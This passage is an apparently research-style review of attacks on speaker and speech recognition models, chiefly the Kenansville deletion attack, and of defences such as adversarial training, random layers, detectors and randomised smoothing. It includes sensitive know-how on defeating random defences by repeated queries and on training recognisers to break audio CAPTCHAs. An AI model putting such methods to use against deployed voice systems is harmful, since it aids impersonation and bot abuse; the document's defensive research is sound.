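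Two further tests could separate the effect of the change's size from the effect of its shape. The first deletes only as much sound as fits within the budget of 0.002 per sample. The second adds the discarded sound d to the recording x instead of subtracting it. The recordings x + d and x − d have the same SNR, and the changes have the same frequencies and peak size. But adding d at most doubles the amplitude of a faint band, which raises its log energy by at most 1.4, while subtracting d can nearly silence the band.

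| Test | Result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Delete sound within the budget | The ordinary model often errs and the PGD-trained model rarely does | Training protects against small deletions, so size is the main problem |
| Delete sound within the budget | Both models often err | The shape of the change defeats the training |
| Add d instead of subtracting it, at about 9 dB | Both changes cause similar numbers of errors | Size matters more than the direction of the change |
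| Add d instead of subtracting it, at about 9 dB | Subtraction causes many more errors | Removal is especially harmful |
| Record the SNR of successful attacks | The SNR is lower for the PGD-trained model | Accuracy hid a benefit of training |

If neither model errs when the deletion fits within the budget, light deletions are harmless even without training, and Kenansville must need larger ones to work. More than one explanation could be correct. Training might protect against deletions up to 35 dB but fail at 20 dB because the change is both large and unusually harmful to the log features.

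A third comparison would give a PGD attacker the same total power as each Kenansville deletion removes. If this attack also reduced the PGD-trained model's accuracy to nearly zero, the failure under Kenansville would need no special explanation. The comparison could not show how harmful deletion is in itself, since the direction of a PGD perturbation is optimized to do as much damage as possible. Random noise of equal power would add a reference whose direction is not optimized.

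At 30 queries per recording for each model, the basic measurement would take about 173,000 queries to cover all 2,887 recordings, fewer than FAKEBOB might use on three. The sample is also large enough to detect small differences. If the difference in SNR between the models had a standard deviation of 8 dB across recordings, the standard error of the average difference would be about 0.15 dB.

To repeat the experiment, other researchers would still have to train both AudioNet models again and add Kenansville to SpeakerGuard themselves. The public description of SpeakerGuard from June 2024 includes the test recordings and the commands for training AudioNet, but Chen and colleagues list only FAKEBOB and SirenAttack as its black-box attacks. The pretrained models they offer for download are for ivector-PLDA and a similar x-vector system.

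## When does adding these attacks to training help?

PGD training left AudioNet's accuracy under Kenansville unchanged, but two teams have also tried training on Kenansville's own output. Abdullah and colleagues trained small speech models on audio without its weakest components, which made the models less sensitive to the attack but much less accurate on ordinary speech. Chen and colleagues added Kenansville to adversarial training for speaker recognition and found no gain in robustness and a significant loss of accuracy on benign audio. The teams used different methods to decide how much sound to delete, which may explain their results better than any special property of the attack.

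### Keyword models trained on cut audio

The first experiment is in an appendix to the 2019 Kenansville preprint. Abdullah and colleagues trained six models to recognise ten spoken keywords, one on ordinary recordings and five on recordings altered by the Fourier version of the attack. Each of the five had its own threshold, set as a percentage of the magnitude of the recording's strongest frequency component, and the program deleted every component below it. A 4% threshold, for example, is 28 dB below the strongest component.

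| Threshold in training | Limit relative to the strongest component | Benign accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No deletion | – | 85% |
| 2% | −34 dB | 78.6% |
| 4% | −28 dB | 70.2% |
| 8% | −22 dB | 57.2% |
| 16% | −16 dB | 47.4% |
| 32% | −10 dB | 37.8% |

Abdullah and colleagues tested resistance by attacking 20 randomly chosen recordings per keyword with increasing distortion. They measured a model's sensitivity by counting the successful attacks that stayed below the GSM line, their limit for intelligible speech. The models trained on cut audio were less sensitive than the ordinary one. In their introduction, the researchers call the improvement slight and the loss of accuracy significant.

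A slight improvement is hard to establish with 200 recordings, because the standard error for one model is about 3.5 percentage points when accuracy is near 50%. There may also be a selection effect. If the team attacked only words that a model had already recognised, the weakest model was tested on only the 38% or so that were easiest for it, which alone would have made it look more robust.

Abdullah and colleagues warned against taking the result as strong evidence that adversarial training works against Kenansville. They pointed out that people may still understand some attack audio above the GSM line, so a model could look robust because the test excluded successful attacks. They also called the experiment preliminary and said it would be wrong to extrapolate trends from it. They thought a proper study would vary the models' settings and use far more audio.

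The experiment was also closer to ordinary data augmentation, in which developers add altered copies of recordings to the training data, than to the usual form of adversarial training. PGD training computes new examples against the current model, whereas each keyword model had one fixed threshold throughout.

### Why benign accuracy fell

Abdullah and colleagues expected benign accuracy to fall because adversarial training often lowers it. But the fall may have a simpler cause. The team apparently trained the five models only on cut audio, and then tested them on complete recordings, which contain faint components that were missing from the training audio. If the models used log features, as most speech models do, adding a faint band can change the input as much as removing it. A model trained on cut audio could then make errors on complete recordings for the same reason that an ordinary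 model makes errors on cut audio.

Deletion can also remove information that a recogniser needs. In a short word, a vowel usually contains the strongest component, so it sets the threshold. A consonant such as "s" spreads its energy over many frequencies at similar strength, so even a low threshold might delete nearly all of it, making "stop" sound more like "top". At a threshold of 32%, only components within 10 dB of the strongest survive, so a large loss is unsurprising.

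Testing each model on audio cut at its own threshold would separate these causes. If the 8% model recognised 80% of words in audio cut at 8%, most of its poor score on complete recordings would come from the mismatch, and training on a mix of complete and cut recordings should recover much of the loss. If it still recognised only 57%, the main problem would be lost information. I expect mismatch to matter most at the low thresholds and lost information at the high ones.

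### From a cautious result to a firm claim

Three years later, Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Attacks as Defenses* that the original Kenansville paper had shown the attack was robust to adversarial training. Hadi Abdullah was the first author of both papers. The earlier paper had reported lower sensitivity after training and then cautioned against relying on it. That result is weak evidence that training helps, but it doesn't show that training fails, so the later claim goes further than the experiment allows.

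The 2022 paper is about audio CAPTCHAs, spoken puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. The roles are reversed here, with the website altering the audio to confuse speech recognisers and the bot's operator training a recogniser to withstand the alteration.

Abdullah and colleagues argue that deletion stops a recogniser from converging in training, because Kenansville deletes different frequencies from two recordings of the same word, making it hard for the model to learn what distinguishes one word from another. The keyword results don't show a failure to converge, since the 2% model still recognised 78.6% of ordinary recordings. Speech recognisers can also learn from some kinds of varied deletion. Developers often blank out random frequency bands during training because this makes the models more accurate.

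The same paper offers another explanation of Kenansville, with the opposite implication for training. The team writes that natural recordings do not contain completely empty frequencies, so recognisers never encounter them in training and make mistakes when they encounter them later. If unfamiliarity is the cause, adding recordings with empty frequencies to the training data should help.

The CAPTCHA team also trained small convolutional networks on speech altered with a stronger method called Yeehaw Junction, which deletes weak frequencies as Kenansville does and then flattens the strongest ones. The team adds noise before testing the result on a recogniser. They altered all 72,800 recordings of 56 words, letters and digits, including those used for testing. The best accuracy was about 51%, with a deletion threshold of 2%. At 5%, it was 41%.

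Because training and test audio matched, mismatch cannot explain these scores. But several other things can:

- The flattening damages the strongest parts of the speech, which Kenansville leaves alone.
- The team weighted accuracy by how often a CAPTCHA designer would use each item, on the assumption that the designer can favour items that trained models find difficult. Plain test accuracy may therefore have been higher.
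- They give no accuracy for the same networks on unaltered audio.
- People struggled too. In a listening study with 201 participants, transcripts of phrases of three or four words needed an average of 1.21 word corrections, or roughly one word in three.

The training was quite useful for the bot's operator. A CAPTCHA typically has six items, so a model that gets 51% of them right solves about 1.8% of whole CAPTCHAs (0.51⁶), which is above the 1% success rate that the team had defined as enough to break the system. Commercial recognisers without this training did far worse. When the team designed the audio to defeat Microsoft Azure, Facebook's Wit returned any text for only 19% of items, so it could solve at most 0.005% of CAPTCHAs. The two tests used different models and perhaps different settings, but the comparison gives little support to the claim that training is useless.

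### Training on Kenansville for speaker recognition

Chen and colleagues report a less favourable result, in which adding Kenansville to adversarial training did not improve robustness against it and significantly lowered benign accuracy. Their brief remark does not include the accuracy figures or the proportion of attacked recordings in each batch.

They suggest a cause for each half of the result. Kenansville's examples have low confidence, which may make them unsuitable for the inner maximization step of adversarial training, which is supposed to find the most harmful change allowed. The large distortion may cause the loss of benign accuracy.

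The first suggestion is right that the attack doesn't match the training objective. Kenansville's binary search looks for the smallest deletion that causes an error, so it returns examples near the decision boundary. Suppose a model first errs after a deletion at 30 dB, where its loss is 0.8, and the loss rises steadily to 4.0 at 20 dB. The search returns the 30 dB version. If the rules allow deletions down to 20 dB, the inner maximum is at 20 dB, where the loss is five times as high.

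Low-confidence examples may still be useful for training. Cross-entropy loss pushes up the correct speaker's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that speaker. If only two speakers have non-negligible probability and the wrong one leads by m in score, then p = 1/(1 + eᵐ) and the loss is ln(1 + eᵐ). The table applies these formulas to the average leads that Chen and colleagues measured on ivector-PLDA, treating its scores as if they came from a neural network.

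| Example | Wrong speaker's lead | Loss | Pressure to correct (maximum 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording the model identifies easily | −5 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| FAKEBOB | 0.10 | 0.74 | 0.52 |
| Kenansville | 2.82 | 2.88 | 0.94 |
| PGD, 100 steps | 67.10 | 67.10 | 1.00 |

PGD's loss is more than 20 times Kenansville's, but both attacks push the model almost equally hard to correct the error. The exact values do not apply to AudioNet, because its scores have a different scale. Still, training on an example just beyond the decision boundary should push the model to move that boundary, and repeated training could move it further each time.

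### An attack without a stopping point

That repeated movement suggests a different explanation for the result, based on how the attack works, though no experiment has confirmed it. PGD stops at its budget, so if the model learns to withstand every change of 0.002 that PGD finds, the training examples become easy and the loss falls. Kenansville has no such limit, so whenever the model learns to cope with one level of deletion, the search raises the threshold until the model fails again.

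The current model therefore gets nearly every Kenansville example wrong, however much it has improved. Later in training, the examples may contain so little of the voice that nobody could identify the speaker. The model must still name the speaker, so it can reduce its loss on these examples only by memorising accidental details. This could damage its performance on ordinary recordings, much as wrong labels would.

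If deletion remained unlimited, training on the deletion with the highest loss would be worse than training on the smallest one that causes an error. The search would tend towards silence, which sounds the same for all 251 speakers. Maximizing the loss makes sense only over changes that leave the correct answer recoverable.

As with the PGD-trained model, accuracy doesn't measure whether training forced the attacker to delete more. Chen and colleagues don't mention any change in SNR in their remark, so they may have found no gain partly because of how they measured it.

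### Training with a distortion limit

A developer could correct these problems by limiting the deletion and choosing the most harmful threshold within the limit:

max over τ ∈ T(x) of L(θ, K(x, τ), y)

K(x, τ) is the recording x after a deletion at threshold τ. T(x) is the set of thresholds that keep the SNR above a chosen minimum, such as 20 dB. Listening tests should determine that minimum, because the speaker has to remain recognisable.

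This search is much easier than PGD's because it only has to set one threshold, not a value for every audio sample. Trying ten thresholds would come close to the maximum loss. The altered audio doesn't depend on the model, so the developer can prepare it in advance. The alteration involves no randomness, as the CAPTCHA team notes, so one copy per setting is enough. Ten versions of AudioNet's 25,652 training recordings would total roughly 830 hours of audio, or about 100 gigabytes in 16-bit format. Computing the loss for all ten takes about a third as much computation as ten PGD steps, because PGD also has to compute gradients.

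Half of each batch should remain unaltered, as in the PGD training of Jati and colleagues. This would address the mismatch that may have hurt the keyword models. The loss will usually rise with the amount deleted, so the search will often return a threshold close to the limit. Drawing some thresholds at random would also train the model on lighter deletions.

Training on these attacks would probably improve accuracy on deletions within the limit but give little protection beyond it, and benign accuracy would drop further as the limit loosens. PGD training with different budgets followed this pattern in Joshi and colleagues' experiments. An attacker could still exceed the limit, but only by making the damage easier to hear. It is harder to predict whether training on the Fourier version would help against the SSA version, which deletes patterns instead of frequencies, so a fair test should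 include both.

### Recognisers trained on degraded speech

Google's two speech models provide some evidence that training on degraded audio helps. The phone model, which Google trained on call recordings, took more distortion to fool than the standard one. Abdullah and colleagues describe the phone model's training as a rudimentary form of adversarial training.

Their transfer table compares the distortion needed to fool each pair of systems. With the SSA version, 78% of the examples that fooled the phone model had at least as much distortion as the average example that fooled the standard model. In the opposite direction, the share was only 13%.

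Phone calls are particularly relevant training data because they already lack many of the faint components that Kenansville deletes. Traditional telephone lines remove most sound above about 3,400 Hz, and mobile codecs discard further detail to save bandwidth. Unlike the keyword models, a model trained on calls learns from deletions that left the speech intelligible, since people were using these calls to talk to each other.

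But the gain was limited, since the attack still fooled the phone model on at least 85% of the words before the audio reached the GSM line. Google has not published enough about the two models to show that the training data caused the difference, and the models may also differ in size or design. The comparison doesn't give either model's accuracy on benign audio, so it is unclear how much accuracy, if any, was lost in exchange for the added resistance.

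In *Dompteur*, Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues (2021) built a speech recogniser that uses a model of human hearing to remove sounds listeners cannot perceive. They trained it on audio processed in this way and report that it remained accurate on ordinary speech. Attackers who knew about the defence could still produce adversarial examples, but had to add noise that people could clearly hear.

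*Dompteur* applies the same processing in training and in use, which avoids the mismatch in the keyword models. Its threshold is also based on human hearing rather than a fixed percentage of the loudest component. If Kenansville deleted only inaudible sound, it should have little effect on such a system, which would already have removed that sound. But Kenansville can also delete audible sound, and *Dompteur* mainly targets attacks that add a hidden command. Its results support training on carefully chosen deletions but do not show how well this would work against Kenansville.

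### The cost of training on FAKEBOB

Training on FAKEBOB examples raises a different problem, which is the amount of computation it requires. The attack limits its perturbation to 0.002 per sample, so its inner maximum is well defined, but its search can run for up to 200 iterations of 300 queries each, or 60,000 evaluations of the model for one example. PGD training uses ten gradient steps per example. Each gradient takes roughly as much computation as three evaluations, so the total is equivalent to about 30 evaluations.

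| Training attack | Evaluations per example | Total for 25,652 recordings and 300 passes |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | equivalent to 30 | 0.23 billion |
| FAKEBOB, full limit | up to 60,000 | up to 462 billion |
| SirenAttack, full limit | up to 225,000 | up to 1,730 billion |

On hardware that evaluates 10,000 recordings a second, the attacks in PGD training would take about six and a half hours. With FAKEBOB, they could take nearly a year and a half. FAKEBOB stops as soon as it succeeds, which would save a lot of time early in training, when the model is easy to fool, but more searches would run to the limit as the model became more robust.

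A developer could shorten the attack to ten iterations of 50 queries, or 500 evaluations, which still takes about 17 times as much computation as PGD. But for a recording of average length, a gradient estimated from 50 queries is only about five times as well aligned with the true gradient as a random direction, so the resulting examples would be poor approximations of the worst case.

The developer of a model like AudioNet has little reason to accept either compromise. The developer can compute the gradients that FAKEBOB has to estimate, and PGD training had already raised accuracy under FAKEBOB to 85.63%, about ten points below benign accuracy. Even perfect protection against FAKEBOB would therefore add only about ten points unless benign accuracy also rose.

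FAKEBOB's examples have lower confidence than Kenansville's. If Chen and colleagues are right that low-confidence examples harm training, FAKEBOB's examples with its usual settings should be even worse to train on than Kenansville's.

Query-based training makes more sense when part of the system blocks the gradients. For example, with constant-bit-rate AAC compression in front of ivector-PLDA, FAKEBOB found errors that PGD with approximate gradients missed. A developer of a neural network with such a component might add a small number of query-based examples to cover errors that PGD misses. Direct evidence that this helps is scarce. Chen and colleagues cite work on SirenAttack and work by Jati and colleagues as showing that adversarial training can make models more robust, but they used PGD in their own main experiments.

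### Training on several kinds of change at once

A voice system has to resist both small additions and deletions, so training only on Kenansville would not be enough. One option is to enlarge the PGD budget until it includes the deletions. A deletion at 20 dB has a tenth of the speech's RMS amplitude over the whole recording. For AudioNet's average recording, which has an RMS amplitude of 0.07, the deletion's L2 norm is about 3.0. Changes within PGD's 0.002 limit have an L2 norm of at most 0.86.

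Training against every change with an L2 norm of 3.0 would cover the deletion, but also an enormous number of more harmful changes that Kenansville cannot make. Joshi and colleagues' model lost 29 points of benign accuracy when they trained it with a budget of 0.01 per sample, which allows an L2 norm of up to 4.3 for a recording of this length. Adding deletions to training as a separate, narrow set should reduce benign accuracy less.

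Image researchers have developed ways to combine such sets. Tramèr and Boneh, who proved that some kinds of robustness conflict, compared training on the single most harmful example across all sets with training on examples from every set. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, combined the attacks in a single search. At each step, their method computes an update for each type of limit and keeps the one that most increases the loss. They used it to train image classifiers against changes limited in the L∞, L2 and L1 norms, where the L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes.

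For a voice system, the simplest version would run PGD and the limited deletion search on each recording and train on whichever result has the higher loss. This targets the worst case, but one attack may supply nearly all the examples. If PGD usually gives the higher loss, as it did on ivector-PLDA, the model will rarely train on deletions. Training on both examples avoids this and lets the developer give each type a fixed share, but it requires a second update.

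Both aims should lead AudioNet to rely on the strong components of speech, which suggests that combining them is less difficult than the conflicting cases in Tramèr and Boneh's proof, though they could still interfere with each other. Settling whether this holds for real voices would require an experiment that reports accuracy at several fixed levels of deletion, under PGD, and on unaltered speech.

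## Can randomness, filtering or certification protect where adversarial training does not?

Chen and colleagues raised the PGD-trained AudioNet's accuracy under the Kenansville attack from 0.03% to about 40% by adding a random step. They tested two different layers that achieved this, one that adds noise to the waveform and one that merges similar frames of the acoustic features. Filters without randomness left accuracy below 1%. Part of the gain may not reflect real robustness, because random outputs disrupt Kenansville's search, and an attacker could overcome this by repeating each query.

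### Feature compression and the random-noise layer

Chen and colleagues devised feature compression (FeCo) to disrupt a perturbation after the system has converted the waveform into features. It treats each frame as a point in space and works in three steps:

1. Multiply the number of frames N by a chosen ratio and round up to get the number of clusters K.
2. Pick K frames at random as starting centres and run k-means, a standard algorithm that assigns each frame to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its frames and repeats.
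3. Replace each cluster with the mean of its frames.

One second of speech has about 100 frames. At a ratio of 0.2, the best value in tests on ivector-PLDA, FeCo groups these frames into 20 clusters, with an average of five frames each, and replaces each cluster with its mean. There are about 5 × 10²⁰ ways to choose 20 starting frames from 100. Many lead to similar clusters, but the clusters and the order of the averaged frames can differ each time the system processes the same recording.

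The random-noise layer is simpler. It adds fresh noise to every input at a fixed signal-to-noise ratio, which was 16 dB on ivector-PLDA.

The team built each defence into AudioNet as a layer and repeated the PGD training with that layer in place. The table shows accuracy when the attacker targeted the complete system.

| Layer added | Benign | PGD, 100 steps | FAKEBOB | Kenansville |
|---|---|---|---|---|
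| None | 95.67% | 53.83% | 85.63% | 0.03% |
| FeCo | 97.81% | 85.50% | 98.08% | 39.94% |
| Random noise | 95.57% | 59.22% | 94.69% | 39.80% |
| Quantisation | 95.74% | 64.08% | 79.84% | 0.31% |
| Average smoothing | 93.59% | 43.12% | 83.55% | 0.03% |
| Median smoothing | 92.76% | 44.13% | 76.38% | 0.17% |
| Down-sampling | 95.32% | 44.06% | 79.91% | 0.69% |

FeCo even improved accuracy on benign audio. Chen and colleagues attribute this to its random clustering, which makes the training data more varied, much as training on altered copies of images helps image classifiers.

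### Why filters did not help

Smoothing and down-sampling are meant to remove the perturbation by removing detail from the waveform. The Kenansville attack itself removes detail, so these filters have no added perturbation to take out and cannot restore what is missing. They are also deterministic, so an attacker who can query the complete system can keep removing detail until the filtered recording causes an error.

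Filters can look much more effective when the attacker ignores them. On ivector-PLDA without adversarial training, median smoothing raised accuracy from 8.0% to 41.8% on Kenansville recordings made without the filter. The PGD-trained AudioNet with median smoothing had 0.17% accuracy when the attack went through the filter. The two systems differ in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of adapting the attack, but the 41.8% is weak evidence of how well the filter would work against an attacker who can query the defended system.

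Low-pass and band-pass filters were unusable with AudioNet because the models trained with them identified only about 2% of unaltered test recordings. Dompteur, the speech recogniser that removes inaudible sound, shows that a model can learn from filtered audio, so the choice of filter and model matters.

### How randomness misleads the search

Kenansville's binary search assumes that each deletion threshold either always causes an error or never does. With a random layer, the same recording can cause an error on one query and not on the next.

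A light deletion might cause an error only 10% of the time. If the error happens to occur when the attacker tries it, the search records a success and rules out all heavier deletions. The system later processes the finished recording with fresh randomness and has a 90% chance of identifying the speaker. If a deletion that usually works happens to fail during the search, the attacker deletes more than necessary, which damages the audio but does not stop the attack.

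In a simple model of this effect, the chance of an error rises steadily from 0 with no deletion to 1 at maximum deletion. The search is then equally likely to end above or below the halfway point, and the finished recording fools the system half the time on average. Accuracy would be about 50% even if the random layer had not made the voice model any better at handling missing sound.

The measured 40% is suspiciously close to that figure. The two random layers also gave almost identical results, even though FeCo was 26 points better under PGD. FeCo was correct on about 1,153 of the 2,887 recordings and random noise on about 1,149. A shared flaw in the search would explain this more easily than two equally strong defences.

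The random-noise layer did not protect ivector-PLDA against Kenansville once the attacker queried through it. Chen and colleagues suggest that the deletions were large enough to outweigh the noise. Randomness therefore does not always produce an accuracy near 50%, and adversarial training may have contributed to the result on AudioNet.

FAKEBOB has a similar difficulty because it compares the system's scores for two slightly different recordings. If the real difference between the scores is 0.07 and randomness shifts each score by about 0.5, the random part of the difference is about ten times the real part. The attacker would need to average about 100 queries for each recording to reduce the random part to the size of the real part.

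FAKEBOB also stops at the system's first error, even if that error occurred by chance. If a recording has a 2% chance of causing an error each time it is checked, 200 checks have a 98% chance of producing at least one. The resulting example would fail on 98% of later attempts. This could explain why accuracy with FeCo was slightly higher under FAKEBOB (98.08%) than without any attack (97.81%).

### Averaging over the randomness

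An attacker can overcome a random defence by looking for a change that works on average. Expectation over transformation (EOT) replaces the loss for a single random draw with the mean over R draws:

(1/R) · Σᵢ L(gᵢ(x), y), for i = 1, …, R

Here gᵢ is the random layer on its i-th draw, x is the altered recording, y is the correct speaker and L includes the rest of the model. A white-box attacker can compute exact gradients for each draw and average them. A black-box attacker cannot hold the draw fixed while changing the recording, so every comparison between two queries includes random noise.

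Chen and colleagues describe EOT as an addition to the white-box attacks, and let FAKEBOB, SirenAttack and Kenansville query the defended system directly. These black-box attacks seem not to have used EOT's averaging, since the paper attributes their poor results to being misled by randomness. However, its summary of the AudioNet experiments could mean that all the attacks used averaging.

For PGD, averaging made a large difference. The first tests used 50 draws per step, which was enough for the random-noise layer but not for FeCo. Accuracy with FeCo kept falling until the attacker used about 275 draws. The team then tuned the step size as well, on 1,000 randomly chosen recordings:

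| Model | First test, 2,887 recordings | Tuned attack, 1,000 recordings | Model evaluations per recording when tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-trained | 53.83% | 47.0% | 100 |
| PGD-trained with FeCo | 85.50% | 60.62% | 27,500 |

Tuning shrank FeCo's advantage from about 32 points to 13.62. The remaining gain is about six times the standard error for two samples of this size, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. A better attack might reduce it further, but FeCo probably makes the model somewhat harder to fool within the budget of 0.002.

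The extra computation is a weaker protection. At 1,000 gradient computations a second, the tuned attack would take 27.5 seconds per recording instead of 0.1, which would hardly deter someone with a copy of the model. The added work matters more to an attacker who must query a service. FAKEBOB can already make up to 60,000 queries per recording, and averaging 50 answers for each query would raise that limit to 3 million.

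The CW2 results also suggest that the first tests overstated FeCo's strength. At a confidence setting of κ = 1, the model withstood 96.0% of the attacks. CW2 has no limit on the size of the change, so such a result usually means that the attack failed for technical reasons. Raising κ to 25 made the attack succeed nearly every time, at an SNR of 15.61 dB and a PESQ score of 1.40. This change was much easier to hear than the one needed to fool the PGD-trained model without FeCo (SNR 36.96 dB), but that attack used κ = 1, so the defence cannot be credited with the whole difference.

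### A fairer Kenansville test

Averaging would take far fewer queries for Kenansville than for FAKEBOB. The attacker could submit each deletion 20 times and count it as a success only if every answer is wrong. A deletion that causes an error half the time would pass this test about once in a million attempts, and one that causes an error 90% of the time would pass about 12% of the time. With the limit of 30 thresholds that Chen and colleagues used, the whole attack would take at most 600 queries.

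This would probably bring accuracy well below 40%, because the attacker would delete more sound until errors became reliable. The SNR would then be the useful measurement, as with PGD training. If the SNR hardly changed, the attacker's faulty search would account for most of the 40% accuracy.

Chen and colleagues also suggest trying NATTACK, an attack that searches for a distribution of harmful perturbations and has defeated random defences for image classifiers. It would be a stronger test than FAKEBOB, but it would not measure resistance to deletion.

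### Putting faint sound back

Random noise also fills the frequencies that the Kenansville attack has emptied, which could protect against it. Abdullah and colleagues tested this on speech recognisers in their 2022 study of audio CAPTCHAs, reasoning that restoring a little power to those frequencies should undo much of the damage.

The logarithm in common acoustic features supports this idea. Reducing a faint band from an amplitude of 0.001 to 0.00001 lowers its log energy by 9.2. If the band also contains noise with an amplitude of 0.0003 before and after the reduction, the drop is only about 2.5. With noise at 0.001, the drop is about 0.7.

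The team tested four commercial recognisers on 560 recordings of single words, letters and digits. They made 230 noisy copies of each altered recording, using five random draws at each of 46 noise levels from 0.001% to 20% of the recording's maximum amplitude. The Kenansville attack counted as successful only if the recogniser returned no text for any of the copies.

The attack had to distort the audio much more to meet this condition. On Google's recogniser, Kenansville had caused errors on more than 90% of recordings with less distortion than GSM, an ordinary mobile codec, introduces. With the noisy copies, it succeeded on only about half. Results were similar for Microsoft Azure and IBM, but not for Facebook's Wit.

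These figures overstate the protection that noise would give a speaker recognition system. Kenansville succeeded only if it defeated all 230 copies, and any text counted as a failure for the attack, even a wrong transcript. That standard suits a CAPTCHA, where a bot's operator can learn from partial or wrong answers. A speaker recognition system has to output one name, and if 229 copies give the wrong speaker, it cannot identify the remaining one as correct.

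Refilling empty bands may still account for some of the random-noise layer's 39.80%. For speech with a root-mean-square amplitude of 0.07, noise 16 dB below the speech has an amplitude of about 0.011, enough to cover many faint components. The model also learns to identify speakers without relying on components quieter than the noise.

The same explanation does not work for FeCo, which adds no noise. Its averaging can reduce an error that varies between frames, but if a band's log energy drops by 4.6 in every frame, the mean drops by 4.6 too. FeCo still reached almost the same accuracy, which again suggests that the attack's search explains the result. A direct test would apply Kenansville to a model trained with noise, using the same noise every time the attacker submits a given recording. The noise would still fill the empty bands, but repeated queries would give consistent answers.

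### Detecting altered recordings

A system could also reject a suspicious recording instead of trying to identify it correctly. The temporal-dependency detector transcribes the first half of a recording separately and compares the result with the transcript of the whole. Abdullah and colleagues tested this detector in the 2019 Kenansville preprint, and FAKEBOB also evades it.

They used 266 recordings altered with the Fourier version of Kenansville and 534 unaltered ones, all from the TIMIT corpus, and transcribed them with Google's recogniser. The detector's area under the curve (AUC) was 0.527. AUC is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen attacked recording a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen normal one, so guessing would score 0.5. According to Abdullah and colleagues, the detector's developers had reported an AUC of 0.936 for the attacks they tested.

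The standard error is about 0.02, so the result is consistent with guessing. A likely reason is that the earlier attacks optimised one perturbation to produce a chosen sentence, and cutting the recording in half disrupts that sentence. Kenansville damages each part of the speech directly, so the recogniser can make the same mistakes in the first half whether or not the second half follows.

Abdullah's team left out the 20% of attacked recordings that produced no transcript. The detector would have classed these recordings as normal, because two empty transcripts match perfectly. An empty transcript for clearly audible speech is a warning sign, so a separate check for empty transcripts might catch some attacks, though the attacker could respond by deleting slightly less.

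For speaker recognition, Chen and colleagues propose comparing the system's answers before and after a transformation. A normal voice should usually keep the same identity, while an adversarial example near the decision boundary should often get a different one. Their ivector-PLDA results allow a rough estimate of how well this would work. Adding noise raised accuracy on existing Kenansville recordings from 8.0% to 40.6% and lowered benign accuracy from 99.8% to 89.2%. A detector that rejected every recording whose answer changed would therefore catch at least 32.6% of the attacks, but it would also reject at least 10.6% of genuine recordings. An attacker who knew about the detector could delete more of the signal to make the wrong answer stable.

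### What randomised smoothing can guarantee

Testing a defence against known attacks cannot rule out a better attack. Certification avoids this problem by proving that no change below a certain size can alter the system's answer, whatever method the attacker uses. Korzh, Karimov and colleagues (2025) applied a method called randomised smoothing to speaker identification in *Certification of Speaker Recognition Models to Additive Perturbations*.

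The method adds random noise to many copies of a recording and averages the model's outputs:

g(x) = E[ f(x + ε) ], where ε ∼ N(0, σ²I)

In this formula, f(x) is the embedding of recording x, and each sample receives independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. If an attacker changes the recording by much less than σ in total L2 norm, the noisy copies before and after the change have almost the same distribution, so their average embeddings must also be close. This lets us calculate a safe radius for each recording.

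Let c₁ and c₂ be the reference embeddings of the nearest and second-nearest enrolled speakers. Korzh and colleagues first calculate

φ = ½ + ⟨g(x), c₁ − c₂⟩ / (2‖c₁ − c₂‖)

The second term measures how clearly the average embedding favours the nearest speaker. The certified radius is then

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(φ)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. No perturbation with an L2 norm below R can change which speaker is nearest to the average embedding.

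Suppose the two reference embeddings have a cosine similarity of 0.5 and the average embedding matches the correct one exactly. Then φ is 0.75, and with σ = 0.01 the radius is 0.0067. More noise increases the radius if φ stays the same, but it also makes the speaker harder to recognise.

In their standard setting, the team used three-second recordings (48,000 samples), 1,118 enrolled speakers and up to 100,000 noisy copies. They tested ECAPA-TDNN and a Pyannote model, which were 95.0% and 88.3% accurate without smoothing. Certified accuracy is the share of recordings that the system identifies correctly and whose radius exceeds a given attack size. With σ = 0.01, the team plotted certified accuracy only for radii up to about 0.006.

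The table compares that radius with other changes to a three-second recording, assuming a root-mean-square speech amplitude of 0.07.

| Change | L2 norm | SNR |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding to 16-bit audio | about 0.002 | 78 dB |
| Certified radius of 0.006 | 0.006 | 68 dB |
| PGD at the full budget of 0.002 per sample | 0.44 | 31 dB |
| Kenansville, as measured on ivector-PLDA | 5.6 | 9 dB |

The certificate covers additive perturbations within its radius, and a deletion is an additive perturbation. But Kenansville's typical change on ivector-PLDA was more than 900 times the certified radius. The PGD budget is about 70 times the radius, and ordinary rounding alone amounts to a third of it.

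More noise cannot close this gap, because no model could identify a speaker through the amount required. With φ = 0.75, a radius of 5.6 would require noise about 120 times as loud as the speech. The standard formula for classifiers, which uses class probabilities instead of embeddings, gives larger radii. But the noise would still have to be about 26 times as loud as the speech, even if the model gave the correct speaker a probability of 99.9% and the next speaker 0.1%.

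A model with a small certified radius may still withstand larger changes. Korzh and colleagues found that both the original and smoothed models withstood far larger changes than the certificate covered when attacked with PGD and other methods. They caution that stronger attacks might narrow this gap.

The certificates can also be wrong, because the software estimates the average from a finite number of noisy copies. The team's formula for the probability of at least one failed estimate is 1 − (1 − α)^(K+1), where K is the number of enrolled speakers and α is the error allowed per estimate. At their standard settings of K = 1,118 and α = 0.001, this probability is 67%. The actual failure rate is probably much lower because the bounds are conservative, but the stated guarantee is weak. Setting α to 0.000001 would reduce the figure to about 0.1%, and the team found that changing α between 0.01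 and 0.0001 had little effect on certified accuracy.

Unlike the AudioNet experiments, certification works for people who enrol after training. It does not cover verification, where the system compares a voice with a single claimed identity. Each certificate also applies to only one recording, so another genuine recording of the same person may have a smaller radius. Computing a certificate takes about 30 seconds with Pyannote and 120 seconds with ECAPA-TDNN.

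The radius is so small partly because the guarantee covers changes in every direction, whereas Kenansville can only remove components from weakest to strongest. Korzh and colleagues note that changing the random distribution could extend smoothing to other kinds of transformation. For Kenansville, that might mean averaging the model's answers over random deletion thresholds.

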